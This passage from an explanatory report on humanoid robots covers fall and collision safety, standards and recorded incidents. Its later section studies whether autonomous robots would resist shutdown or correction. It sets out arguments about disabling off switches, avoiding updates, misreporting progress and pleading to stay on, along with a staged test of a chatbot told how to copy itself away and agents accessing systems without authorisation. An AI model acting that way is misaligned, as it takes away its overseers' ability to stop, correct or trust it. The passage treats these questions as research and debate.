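The evidence is better on what happens to a person who is mistaken for a machine. People cooperated less with a human partner when Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told them the partner was a bot. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues also found that people show less generosity and moral concern towards machines. Someone mistaken for an android would probably get less help, and people would probably feel less bad about refusing it.

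We can only predict how often observers would mistake people for androids outside a laboratory, and the answer depends heavily on how common androids are. Suppose one stranger in a thousand is an android, and an observer correctly suspects 70 per cent of androids but also wrongly suspects 5 per cent of people. Among 100,000 strangers, she would suspect 70 androids and 4,995 people, or about 71 people for every android. If half of all strangers were androids, her suspicions would be right 14 times for every mistake. Suspicion would therefore harm innocent people most while androids were still rare but everybody had heard of them.

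That calculation assumes that people wonder whether strangers are machines. So far most don't, and they may never start. If androids are rare and a mistake does little harm, it makes sense to hold the door for whoever is behind you without wondering whether they are human. Suspicion is more likely to harm people who ask strangers for something substantial, such as a lift after a breakdown on a dark road, when a passing driver has only a few seconds to decide and no easy way to check.

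## Can a humanoid robot be made safe to be near?

A humanoid can hurt people by falling on them, gripping too hard, or doing something any sensible person would know not to do. Engineers can reduce the danger from its weight and strength, though this usually makes it less useful, but they are much further from giving it good judgement. The evidence comes from robots that look like machines, but most of it also applies to androids because looking human doesn't change how a robot falls.

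### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When a factory robot arm malfunctions, a worker presses the emergency stop. In a Category 0 stop, the button immediately cuts power to the motors. Bolts hold the arm to the floor and brakes usually hold its joints, so it stays in place.

A two-legged humanoid can't safely stop this way because it is dynamically stable, meaning that it needs constant power to stay balanced. Its weight sits high above two small feet, so whenever it starts to lean, its motors must quickly move a foot or swing the body back. Cutting the power in mid-stride leaves it no way to catch itself. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made somebody press the button. Bivans is chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, which sells safety controllers, so he has a commercial reason to call the older methods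 inadequate, but his argument is physically sound.

Take a robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, and treat it as a rigid pole hinged at the feet. Its centre of mass starts 0.9 metres above the floor, so a complete fall releases

energy = mass × gravity × height = 80 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

The top of such a pole hits the floor at √(3 × gravity × length), or about 7.3 metres per second (26 kilometres an hour). A fall from a five-degree lean takes about 1.3 seconds. These numbers are rough because a real robot has joints that fold. Still, someone standing within reach would have about a second to notice and move away, which is not long for an office worker and probably too short for a care home resident.

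The weight in this example is realistic. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned that a humanoid "can fall over and crush you" if it loses power.

### Ways to prevent falls and soften collisions

Designers can start by using a Category 1 stop, in which the robot uses its motors to come to rest and only then switches them off. Agility Robotics built this into its humanoid Digit, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot has to finish in a posture that needs no power, such as sitting or kneeling, or it will fall over when the motors switch off.

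That won't help if the battery dies or a knee motor fails, because the robot needs both to sit down. Neura Robotics, a German company, has tried to address this in its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, told Mint that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. This releases roughly as much energy as toppling over, but most of it should go into the robot's legs and the floor beneath it rather than into somebody standing a metre away. A crawling child or a dog at its feet would still be in danger.

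Other companies avoid the problem by leaving off the legs. Dexmate, in California, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall". That may be too strong a claim for a robot with long arms that reaches up to warehouse shelves, but the robot does stay upright when it loses power. It can't climb stairs, and this solution won't work for an android that has to walk and pass for a person.

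Collisions need different measures. One is to limit how hard the motors can push and how fast the arms can move, so that a blow stays below the level that injures a given part of the body. According to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, an international committee is working on ISO 15066-1, a new document that sets out these thresholds, to replace one from 2016. These limits suit robot arms well. Five kilograms of arm moving at one metre per second carries only 2.5 joules, less than 0.5% of the energy the falling robot releases. But the limits can't reduce the force of a fall, which comes from gravity rather than the motors.

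They also conflict with heavy work. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told Mint that his robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. That is fine for pushing a hospital cart, but a robot that lifts patients or heavy boxes needs enough strength to hurt somebody. It has to rely on its sensors to use that strength only when nobody is in the way.

Padding softens collisions without depending on sensors. The humanoid Figure 03 has foam-padded limbs and fingertips that can detect a force of three grams, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. Foam spreads a blow over a larger area and a slightly longer time. This probably helps a lot when the robot bumps someone's elbow, but only a little when it has fallen on someone.

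Agility designed its newest humanoid, Digit 5, to take a safe posture before anyone is close enough to get hurt. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company kept earlier Digits behind barriers but built this one to work without them. It warns people with lights and sounds before it moves, and when it detects someone, it can go round them, stand still or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The movement makes a fall less dangerous, though it looks like fear. Halving the height of the robot's centre of mass halves the energy of a fall and shortens its reach.

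However, the robot has to kneel in time. Suppose it needs two seconds to detect a person and get down. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, and the robot could still topple 1.8 metres in their direction while getting down. It would therefore have to start when the person was about five metres away. That is easy in an open warehouse, but at a blind corner or in a kitchen, the person may already be closer than that when the robot first sees them. In a family home, a robot that knelt whenever anyone came within five metres would spend most of the day kneeling.

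Digit 5 is a real advance if it works as described. Agility's Melonee Wise had earlier said, in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with workers. So far, the evidence that Digit 5 is cooperatively safe comes mainly from Agility itself, and customers get early access only in the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids, including Digit 5, are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

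### What the standards cover

Safety standards specify which hazards manufacturers must consider and how their machines must address them. Existing standards leave a gap for humanoid robots, described in a proposal published by the British standards body BSI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill part of that gap.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
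|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, mainly fixed arms | Risks from a robot moving about |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Machines that must balance |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes, public places, and robots whose travel an operator controls entirely |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes and personal care | Industrial workplaces |

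ISO 25785-1 applies to any industrial mobile robot that could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has. Defining the category by balance avoids having to define a humanoid, which experts could not easily agree on, Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"* (2026). The more than 120 experts involved, from 17 countries, began meeting in July 2025. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard.

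ISO still listed the document as a committee draft in September 2026. Once the committee agrees, it becomes a draft international standard, which at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote must approve (ISO, 2026) before a final vote. The contents could still change a good deal before anyone has to meet them. A planned second part will cover fitting these robots into particular workplaces.

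The exclusion of public places matters most for androids. DroidUp and XPeng plan to put Moya and IRON in places open to the public, such as museums and car showrooms, so ISO 25785-1 would not apply there even after it is published.

ISO 13482 is the natural standard for robots that work in homes and care. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a survey of the risks from AI systems with bodies and the rules that apply to them, date its revision to 2025. They describe it as emphasising reliable sensors, ways of handling uncertainty, and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. That would help a robot that mistook a glass door for a gap. But in Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*|

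According to a set of slides by a director of the standards body ASTM International, balance is the top safety concern for humanoids, and no current standard fully addresses it.

ISO also has a working draft, ISO 25874, of requirements common to industrial and service robots. Under the draft, service robots may serve people of any age or ability. None of these documents covers whether a robot looks like a person. Prather recommends classifying humanoids by what they can do, where they work and what risks they create, rather than by appearance. That makes sense for falls, but he also says that people expect empathy and intuition from a robot that acts like a human, so appearance must matter to some extent.

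Standards are voluntary, but Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes safety tests compulsory. Perlo and colleagues quote its rule that a machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An inspector can check whether a robot that paints car doors follows this rule, but checking a robot that does whatever its owner asks is much harder because nobody has defined its task in advance.

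### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rachman and colleagues give a simple example of why an impressive robot may still be unsafe. If it acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes daily. Most will be harmless, such as putting a cup down in the wrong place. The number of harmful ones is

harmful errors a year = movements a day × 365 × error rate × share of errors that hurt someone

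Nobody has measured that last share for humanoids, so it has to be an assumption. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Assumed share of errors that hurt someone | Harmful errors a year at 99% success | Success rate needed for one harmful error a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 99.73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 37 | 99.973% |
| 1 in 100 | 365 | 99.9973% |

If one error in a thousand is harmful, the robot can make at most one error in every 3,650 movements, so it has to be about 37 times as reliable as it was at 99 per cent. If one error in a hundred is harmful, it can make at most one error every three or four days.

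Even one harmful error per robot per year is too many for a product that sells widely. If each of the roughly 82,000 humanoids projected to ship in 2026 hurt somebody once a year, they would cause about 225 injuries a day. Some would only be bruises, but no household appliance could stay on the market with that record.

The calculation also treats errors as evenly spread, which they won't be. A robot may work perfectly for months and then fail repeatedly on the day a family puts up a Christmas tree. Its average success rate would hardly change, but the family would face all the danger on that one day.

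Manufacturers can't easily prove that a robot meets such a target by running it. If the true rate were one harmful error a year, the robot would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through three years without one. So a manufacturer needs about three harm-free years from one robot, or one from each of three robots, before it can be fairly confident that the rate is below one a year. To show a rate below one error per thousand years, it needs about 3,000 harm-free robot-years, and a software update may mean starting the count again.

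Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of round-the-clock work. Even if no one was injured in that time, we could infer little from this record about how safe it is to stand beside Digit, because the earlier models worked behind barriers.

Engineers therefore add a second, simpler system to protect people nearby from the robot's mistakes. If one error in a hundred is harmful, a robot with 99 per cent success needs a protective system that stops 364 of its 365 harmful errors each year, or 99.7 per cent. That is demanding, but more realistic than making a large AI model almost perfect. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit has a safety controller rated at "performance level d", which in the usual machinery standard means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The rating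 covers the controller's own safety functions, such as carrying out a stop, but not the decisions of the AI that steers the robot.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for this separation, with safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right. Bivans thinks simple safety systems are too conservative and stop robots that are doing no harm, so he proposes a middle layer that interprets the situation and slows or reroutes the robot before an emergency stop becomes necessary. For a balancing robot, fewer sudden stops would also mean fewer falls. But the more a safety layer has to interpret, the more mistakes it can make, so the robot would still need a simple layer underneath.

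The 99.7 per cent figure also depends on the two systems failing independently. If the AI and the safety system use the same camera, and dirt on the lens hides a person in the corridor, both will fail together.

### Harm that depends on what things mean

A robot that keeps its balance and avoids every collision can still hurt someone. Rachman and colleagues open with a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". If the robot fills the bath with scalding water, it has moved without error but failed at semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and how people use them.

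A project at Carnegie Mellon University gives more everyday examples. Pouring water into a cup is safe, but doing it beside a power socket is dangerous. A robot can tip a closed box while lifting it, but tipping an open one spills the contents. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, and its hand could pass every force test while doing so.

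Researchers have studied such questions less than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic, physical and operational safety as separate layers, so that one can catch failures another misses. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers have tried to build the semantic layer by giving robots a "constitution", a set of written rules that a model uses to judge a proposed action. The researchers had AI models generate rules from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then add exceptions, rather than writing all the rules by hand.

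The exceptions are necessary because simple rules forbid too much. "Never hand anyone a knife" protects a toddler but also stops the robot from passing a knife to a cook. "Never hand a child a knife" fixes that, but still stops it from giving a twelve-year-old a butter knife for toast. Each exception makes the rule more sensible but adds something the robot has to recognise correctly.

Sermanet and colleagues also built the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can judge if an action is safe or desirable in a particular situation. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent agreement with human judgements, so roughly one answer in six was wrong. It still did better than constitutions written by people and models without a constitution. A household robot would make dangerous choices less often than that, because the benchmark concentrates on awkward situations and most of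 a robot's day is routine. But nobody can estimate injuries per year from the score without knowing how often awkward situations arise.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) found that language models accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful tasks for a robot, including taking away people's mobility aids. A model may miss the danger because taking away a walking frame sounds like picking up any other object. The models responded in text and did not control a working robot, and the work first appeared in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would make the same mistake. It does show that a model can discuss a task fluently without accounting for how it would affect someone.

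Google DeepMind has since reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model acts more appropriately around people when it reasons about the risks before moving. This is plausible, because the model could then notice a toddler nearby before picking up a knife. But the company illustrates the claim with safe decisions it selected itself, which don't show how often the model fails. Perlo and colleagues note that few benchmarks exist for AI systems with bodies.

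Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the Carnegie Mellon project gives two reasons not to rely on that alone. Some dangerous situations are too rare to appear much in training, and training does not guarantee what a model will do when it acts.

A separate safety layer is also less useful here than it is for collisions. A simple sensor can detect that an arm is too close to a face, but recognising that a bottle contains bleach, or that the person asking for a third dose of medicine has dementia, takes something like the model that made the mistake. Sometimes the household can remove the hazard instead. A valve that limits the temperature of the hot tap will protect the resident in the bath whatever the robot decides. Locking the knives in a drawer will keep the robot away from them, but it will also make the robot less useful for cooking.

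Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have also hijacked robots in security demonstrations and made them act dangerously. So it is not enough for a robot to behave well with an honest owner.

### Injuries and near misses

Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt someone. This is mildly reassuring at best, because makers have an interest in saying so, there are still few humanoids, and many of those at work have been behind barriers.

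In the best-documented incident, in March 2026, a woman in Macau was looking at her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. According to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026), police said the robot had not touched or injured her, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, and soon returned home.

People joked online that officers had arrested the robot. Police said they did not seize it, and told its operator to avoid alarming passers-by. The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026) reports that the head of the education centre that owned the robot said it had been running on programmed instructions with remote supervision. He said it was waiting behind the woman on a narrow pavement, and its lights may have startled her when she turned round. He had an obvious reason to describe the robot favourably, but his account fits what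 the police said. Somebody had put the robot where she wasn't expecting it, and it doesn't seem to have decided to bother her.

Two other incidents spread mainly as video. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, an Israeli summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a humanoid that kicked a child during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. Official reports said the child was not badly hurt, and the show stopped at once. A robot in a California restaurant began moving uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners.

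The videos are good evidence that robots made these movements near people, but they reveal little about why. A robot performing a fixed kicking routine may have had no way to detect a child, in which case whoever let the child stand there was at fault. The restaurant robot could have had a software fault or received a bad command. Neither clip shows an AI system choosing to hurt anyone, though viewers may easily think so because the robots have arms and legs.

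We can't estimate from three incidents how often humanoids hurt people. Warehouses have used other kinds of robot for longer, and Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled machines. Such a rise might come from collisions, but also from injuries that would not appear in any video, caused by people having to work faster to keep up with the robots.

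### What a human appearance adds

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of AI systems with bodies into four kinds, one of which is physical injury. Human likeness affects some of the other three more than it affects the risk of injury.

| Kind of risk | Examples from Perlo and colleagues | What passing for human would change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, accidents | People would misjudge how the robot moves and how to stop it |
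| Informational | Recording people without consent, spreading false information | People might not know that a machine was recording them |
| Economic | Lost jobs, wealth and power concentrated among robot owners | Little, outside jobs that depend on a human face |
| Social | Discrimination, unclear responsibility, unhealthy attachment | People might grow attached without knowing to what, and not know whom to hold responsible |

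The physical risks start with the robot's skin and clothes, which can block sensors and trap heat. XPeng gave both problems among its reasons for moving to a plainer IRON. A coat over a chest camera could leave the robot unable to see a child in front of it, and skin that holds in heat could make a motor or processor shut down, which may cause a balancing robot to fall. Engineers can design around these problems by putting sensors in the eyes or using thin, breathable materials, and soft skin can also cushion a knock. But each solution has to work with whatever clothes the robot is wearing.

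A robot that passes for human also can't use some of the best safety features. Digit 5 flashes lights and makes sounds before it moves, but an android that did so would reveal that it was a machine. Kneeling whenever a colleague approached would also reveal it, and a large red stop button on the chest would be even more obvious. If the designer hides the button under a shirt collar, the owner may know where it is, but a stranger whose hand is caught in the robot's grip won't.

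People would also expect the robot to react like a person. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor usually sort out who goes first with a glance and a half-step. Someone might get hurt by relying on an android to pull in its shoulder as they squeeze past, or to let go of them when they shout "ow". A robot could learn to do these things, and a human-like face could help show where it is about to go.

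The incident in Macau might not have happened if the robot had passed for human. People are used to strangers standing behind them on the pavement, so the woman's heart might not have raced. But a less alarming robot can also make people less careful around a heavy machine that could fall.

Mistaking a robot for a person could do most harm when the robot falls. People will probably jump back from an obvious robot that starts to topple, but if they think a man is fainting, somebody nearby may try to catch him and end up under 80 kilograms of metal. Once the robot is on the floor, they may kneel beside it, loosen its collar and feel for a pulse, with their fingers close to joints that could start moving again.

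## Could people lose control of robots that make their own decisions?

People lose control of a robot when they can no longer reliably correct, stop or recall it, which could happen even if it never falls over or grips too hard. A stop button protects people only if somebody presses it and it has not been disabled. The standard argument shows that a robot pursuing a goal can have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, though it is much less certain whether real robots would act on that reason. Human likeness adds a different weakness, because people may hesitate to switch off something that seems alive, or may not realise that it has a switch.

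### From a goal to a reason to resist

Turing and Wiener had already worried about machines that people couldn't stop, but *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, set out the argument that researchers now dispute. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unplugging it would end its games, so if it picks its actions by how much good chess will follow, it has a reason to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

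In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this into a claim called instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so he expects intelligent machines to pursue them even when their final goals are very different. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

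The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a robot that fetches coffee, which is closer to the household robots that companies hope to sell. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The robot chooses whatever action makes it most likely to deliver the coffee.
2. It can predict that somebody might switch it off on the way.
3. A robot that is off delivers no coffee.
4. Disabling the switch therefore makes delivery more likely.
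5. If the robot is able to disable the switch, and nothing else counts against doing so, it will.

Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee, and the only thing that can go wrong is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off before it gets back. Disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99 to 100 per cent, so a robot with no other goal will disable it. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a version from an online debate in which Russell instead gives the robot a button that switches off the human. He calls the result "a simple mathematical observation". That description is accurate within his model, because coffee is the only reward and pressing the button carries no penalty.

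A robot in a real building could resist shutdown in undramatic ways, such as taking a route that avoids the person with the remote control or reporting that a job is going well when it isn't. It might also resist correction. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine that aims to play good chess should resist a change of goal that would make it play less chess. For a household robot, that would mean avoiding a software update.

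### Which steps critics dispute

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. This is a good answer to the worry that robots will fear death, but a robot can have a reason to protect itself without any instinct. Russell's coffee robot protects itself only because it can't deliver coffee if it no longer works.

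The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, also rejects the comparison with living things. The summary of Human Progress' edition of the essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, adds that people can give a well-designed system goals that are conditional and under outside control. For example, a robot could be told to fetch the coffee unless somebody says stop, so that stopping would not count as failure. Such a condition is hard to specify. In an early attempt to write one mathematically, Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, which means a coffee robot might switch itself off before it reached the café.

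Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a narrower objection. It argues that a chess program's goal concerns only the board and the program searches only among chess moves, so no amount of computing power would lead it to guard its plug. That seems right about chess programs. The essay anticipates the reply that somebody could widen the search, and a robot that plans in a kitchen has to consider people, doors and sockets. Whether it also plans around its own off switch depends on its training.

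J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the most careful attack on the argument as a whole. He grants that a superintelligent machine has desires, treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. He finds that the machine would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and choose acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to protect its own survival or gather resources.

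Gallow's case rests largely on the difference between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a robot whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

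Gallow's result is less reassuring about robots than it first looks. Companies train robots to finish jobs rather than giving them random desires, and a robot usually has to be on to finish a job. Gallow notes that training for a task may make a desire to do that task more likely, but he sets the point aside. He does find a tendency to preserve desires, so the theory gives more support to the worry that robots will resist correction than to the worry that they will resist shutdown. A robot might let people switch it off for the night but still have a reason to avoid an update that would change its purpose.

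Real robots will also have more than one goal. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. In the coffee example, disabling the switch gains the robot one hundredth of a delivery. If it counts interfering with a person as a fiftieth as bad as a failed delivery, it will leave the switch alone. But if it expected somebody to switch it off half the time, it would gain half a delivery by interfering, and that penalty would be far too small to stop it. Designers would need a restraint strong enough to work even when the robot has the most to gain by interfering.

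Taking over goes further than resisting shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that artificial agents may tend to preserve their options, but points out that permanently disempowering humanity requires enormously more. Keeping a spare battery, for example, would preserve a robot's options without giving it power over people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reviews the dispute and concludes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general argument that machines seek power by default. The claim is therefore unproven, but it has not been shown to be false.

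Defenders of the argument have started to state it more modestly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans are a liability to almost any goal-directed agent because they can veto its plans, but concedes to Gallow that this is "an incentive, not a prediction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise says that not every AI system will try to protect itself.

Staged tests provide some evidence, though people read a lot into them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then told it that the company no longer wanted this and was shutting it down as a result, and spelled out how it might copy itself to a new server. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems want to survive as people do. When the magazine asked whether he meant a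 survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals, as Omohundro and Russell do. A test like this can show that a model will follow the reasoning when somebody lays it out, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a robot with an ordinary job would reason that way by itself.

### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

A robot might learn a good deal from being switched off, but only if it is unsure what its owner wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small mathematical game. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives a person the chance to press its off switch. The robot aims for whatever is best for that person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

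Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 30 per cent chance that they include letters from her late husband, in which case it is worth −20. If the robot switches itself off, nothing happens, which is worth 0.

acting at once = (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1

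asking an owner who always judges rightly = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7

The robot should ask the owner, because she knows what is in the pile. If she presses the switch, the papers must have mattered, so she was right to press it even by the robot's own standard.

Real owners make mistakes. Let *h* be the probability that she fails to stop the robot when the action is bad, perhaps because she is on the telephone or trusts it too much. Asking is then worth

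(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20 × *h*) = 7 − 6*h*

| *h* | Value of asking | Advantage over acting at once | Bad actions per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Asking does at least as well as acting here if the owner stops only bad actions, because even if she stops nothing, the result is the same as if the robot had simply acted. Asking can do worse if she also stops good actions. If she decided by coin toss, asking would be worth only 0.5, half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Asking also takes time, and if the delay lowers the payoff by 1, the robot should ask only when *h* is below about 0.83.

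The robot's willingness to wait depends on how unsure it is. If it is sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 10 and asking can't be worth more, so any chance that the owner will wrongly stop it gives it a reason to bypass her. This is dangerous when the robot is sure but wrong. Designers can't solve this by making robots doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure does little useful work. In the researchers' calculations, this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

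The robot may also have other ways to find out. If it could read the papers and judge them perfectly, it would get the full 7 without asking the owner, which is better than relying on anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable its switch, gather the information, and only then decide whether it should have been off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) described the original assumptions about robot beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and so extended the mathematics to any pattern of both.

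Today's robots don't work this way, because nobody writes this calculation into a foundation model. Engineers who wanted a robot to defer for these reasons would have to train it to have the right kind of doubt, then find a way to check that the training had worked.

### How likeness gets into the sum

Human likeness can make a robot harder to control without changing its goals, because it can raise *h*. A stranger who mistakes an android for a man won't look for a switch, so her *h* for the switch is 1, though she could still shout at the android or call the police. An owner knows that the android is a machine but may feel cruel pressing the switch. If likeness raised *h* from 0.1 to 0.5, bad actions would rise from 3 to 15 in every hundred proposals, even though the robot asked permission every time.

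A higher *h* also weakens the robot's reason to ask, reducing the advantage of asking from 5.4 to 3, if the robot estimates *h* accurately. But if it overestimates how well people supervise it, it will keep asking people who no longer really check.

The two kinds of robot have opposite interests in *h*. A robot that aims at its owner's good does better when she judges well, so it has a reason to be easy to stop. But a robot that is sure of its goal does better if she can't bring herself to press the switch, and appealing for mercy may be the easiest way to achieve that. A company might program the same appeal for commercial reasons, such as to keep customers from cancelling a subscription, and the owner would hear the same words in either case.

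### When a robot asks people not to switch it off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested such an appeal in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* Participants spent about ten minutes with a small NAO humanoid, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

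Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they did so because they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

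The researchers also varied the robot's manner. It joked and talked about its birthday with some people and was strictly businesslike with others, but this made no significant difference to whether they switched it off. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, perhaps because the outburst surprised them. The plea seems to have protected the robot more than ten minutes of friendly conversation did.

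An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a puzzle game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre tabletop robot with an expressive cat's face. According to the instructions, they would have to switch it off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

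People who had played with an intelligent, agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average to turn the dial all the way, against 11.8 seconds for an unintelligent, disagreeable one. Those averages come from groups of eight and eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat them with "great care". If the difference is even roughly accurate, it matters for a robot that can walk. At 1.4 metres per second, a robot would cover about 48 metres in 34.5 seconds and about 17 metres in 11.8.

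The wording of the instruction may explain why nearly a third of Horstmann's participants, who were given a choice, refused to switch the robot off, while none of Bartneck's, who were given an order, did. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reported that an observing scientist forced Bartneck's participants to comply, but according to the paper they were alone with the robot and free to leave it on. If an order is enough, a workplace could keep *h* low with a rule about who switches the robot off and when. The obedience that led people to follow faulty robots might then improve safety.

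Horstmann's 30 per cent would be the wrong value for *h* in the formula, because her robot was doing nothing bad and leaving it on hurt nobody. With only 43 participants, the true share could be between about 19 and 45 per cent, and nearly all of them were students. Even with no refusals among 38 people, the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent. Someone who sees a robot filling a bath with scalding water may press the button without a thought for its feelings. On the other hand, these people had known a toy-sized machine for less than a quarter of an hour, and neither experiment shows what a widower would do with a lifelike companion he had lived with for three years.

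### What changes when the software has a body

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Those agents were only software. A robot running similar software could have the same tendencies inside a building, but its body would give people several ways to stop it.

The most obvious way to stop a robot is to cut off its power. Software runs in data centres that may serve thousands of other customers, so cutting the electricity there is expensive. A robot runs on a battery, so its owner can lock the charging cabinet and wait for the battery to run out. This would be harder with an android that passes for human, because it could recharge at a socket in a café without anyone questioning it.

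Robot bodies also wear out, unlike programs, though the computers that run programs wear out too. Suppose each robot needs one new part for every thousand hours of work. The 82,000 humanoids projected to ship this year would need nearly 2,000 parts a day if they worked round the clock. For now, people make, deliver and fit most of those parts.

Robots' limited speed also helps people keep control. A software agent can send thousands of messages before anyone has read the first, but a robot crosses a room at roughly the pace of a person, so anyone present has time to notice what it is doing. That doesn't help when the harm takes only a second, such as when a robot drops a child.

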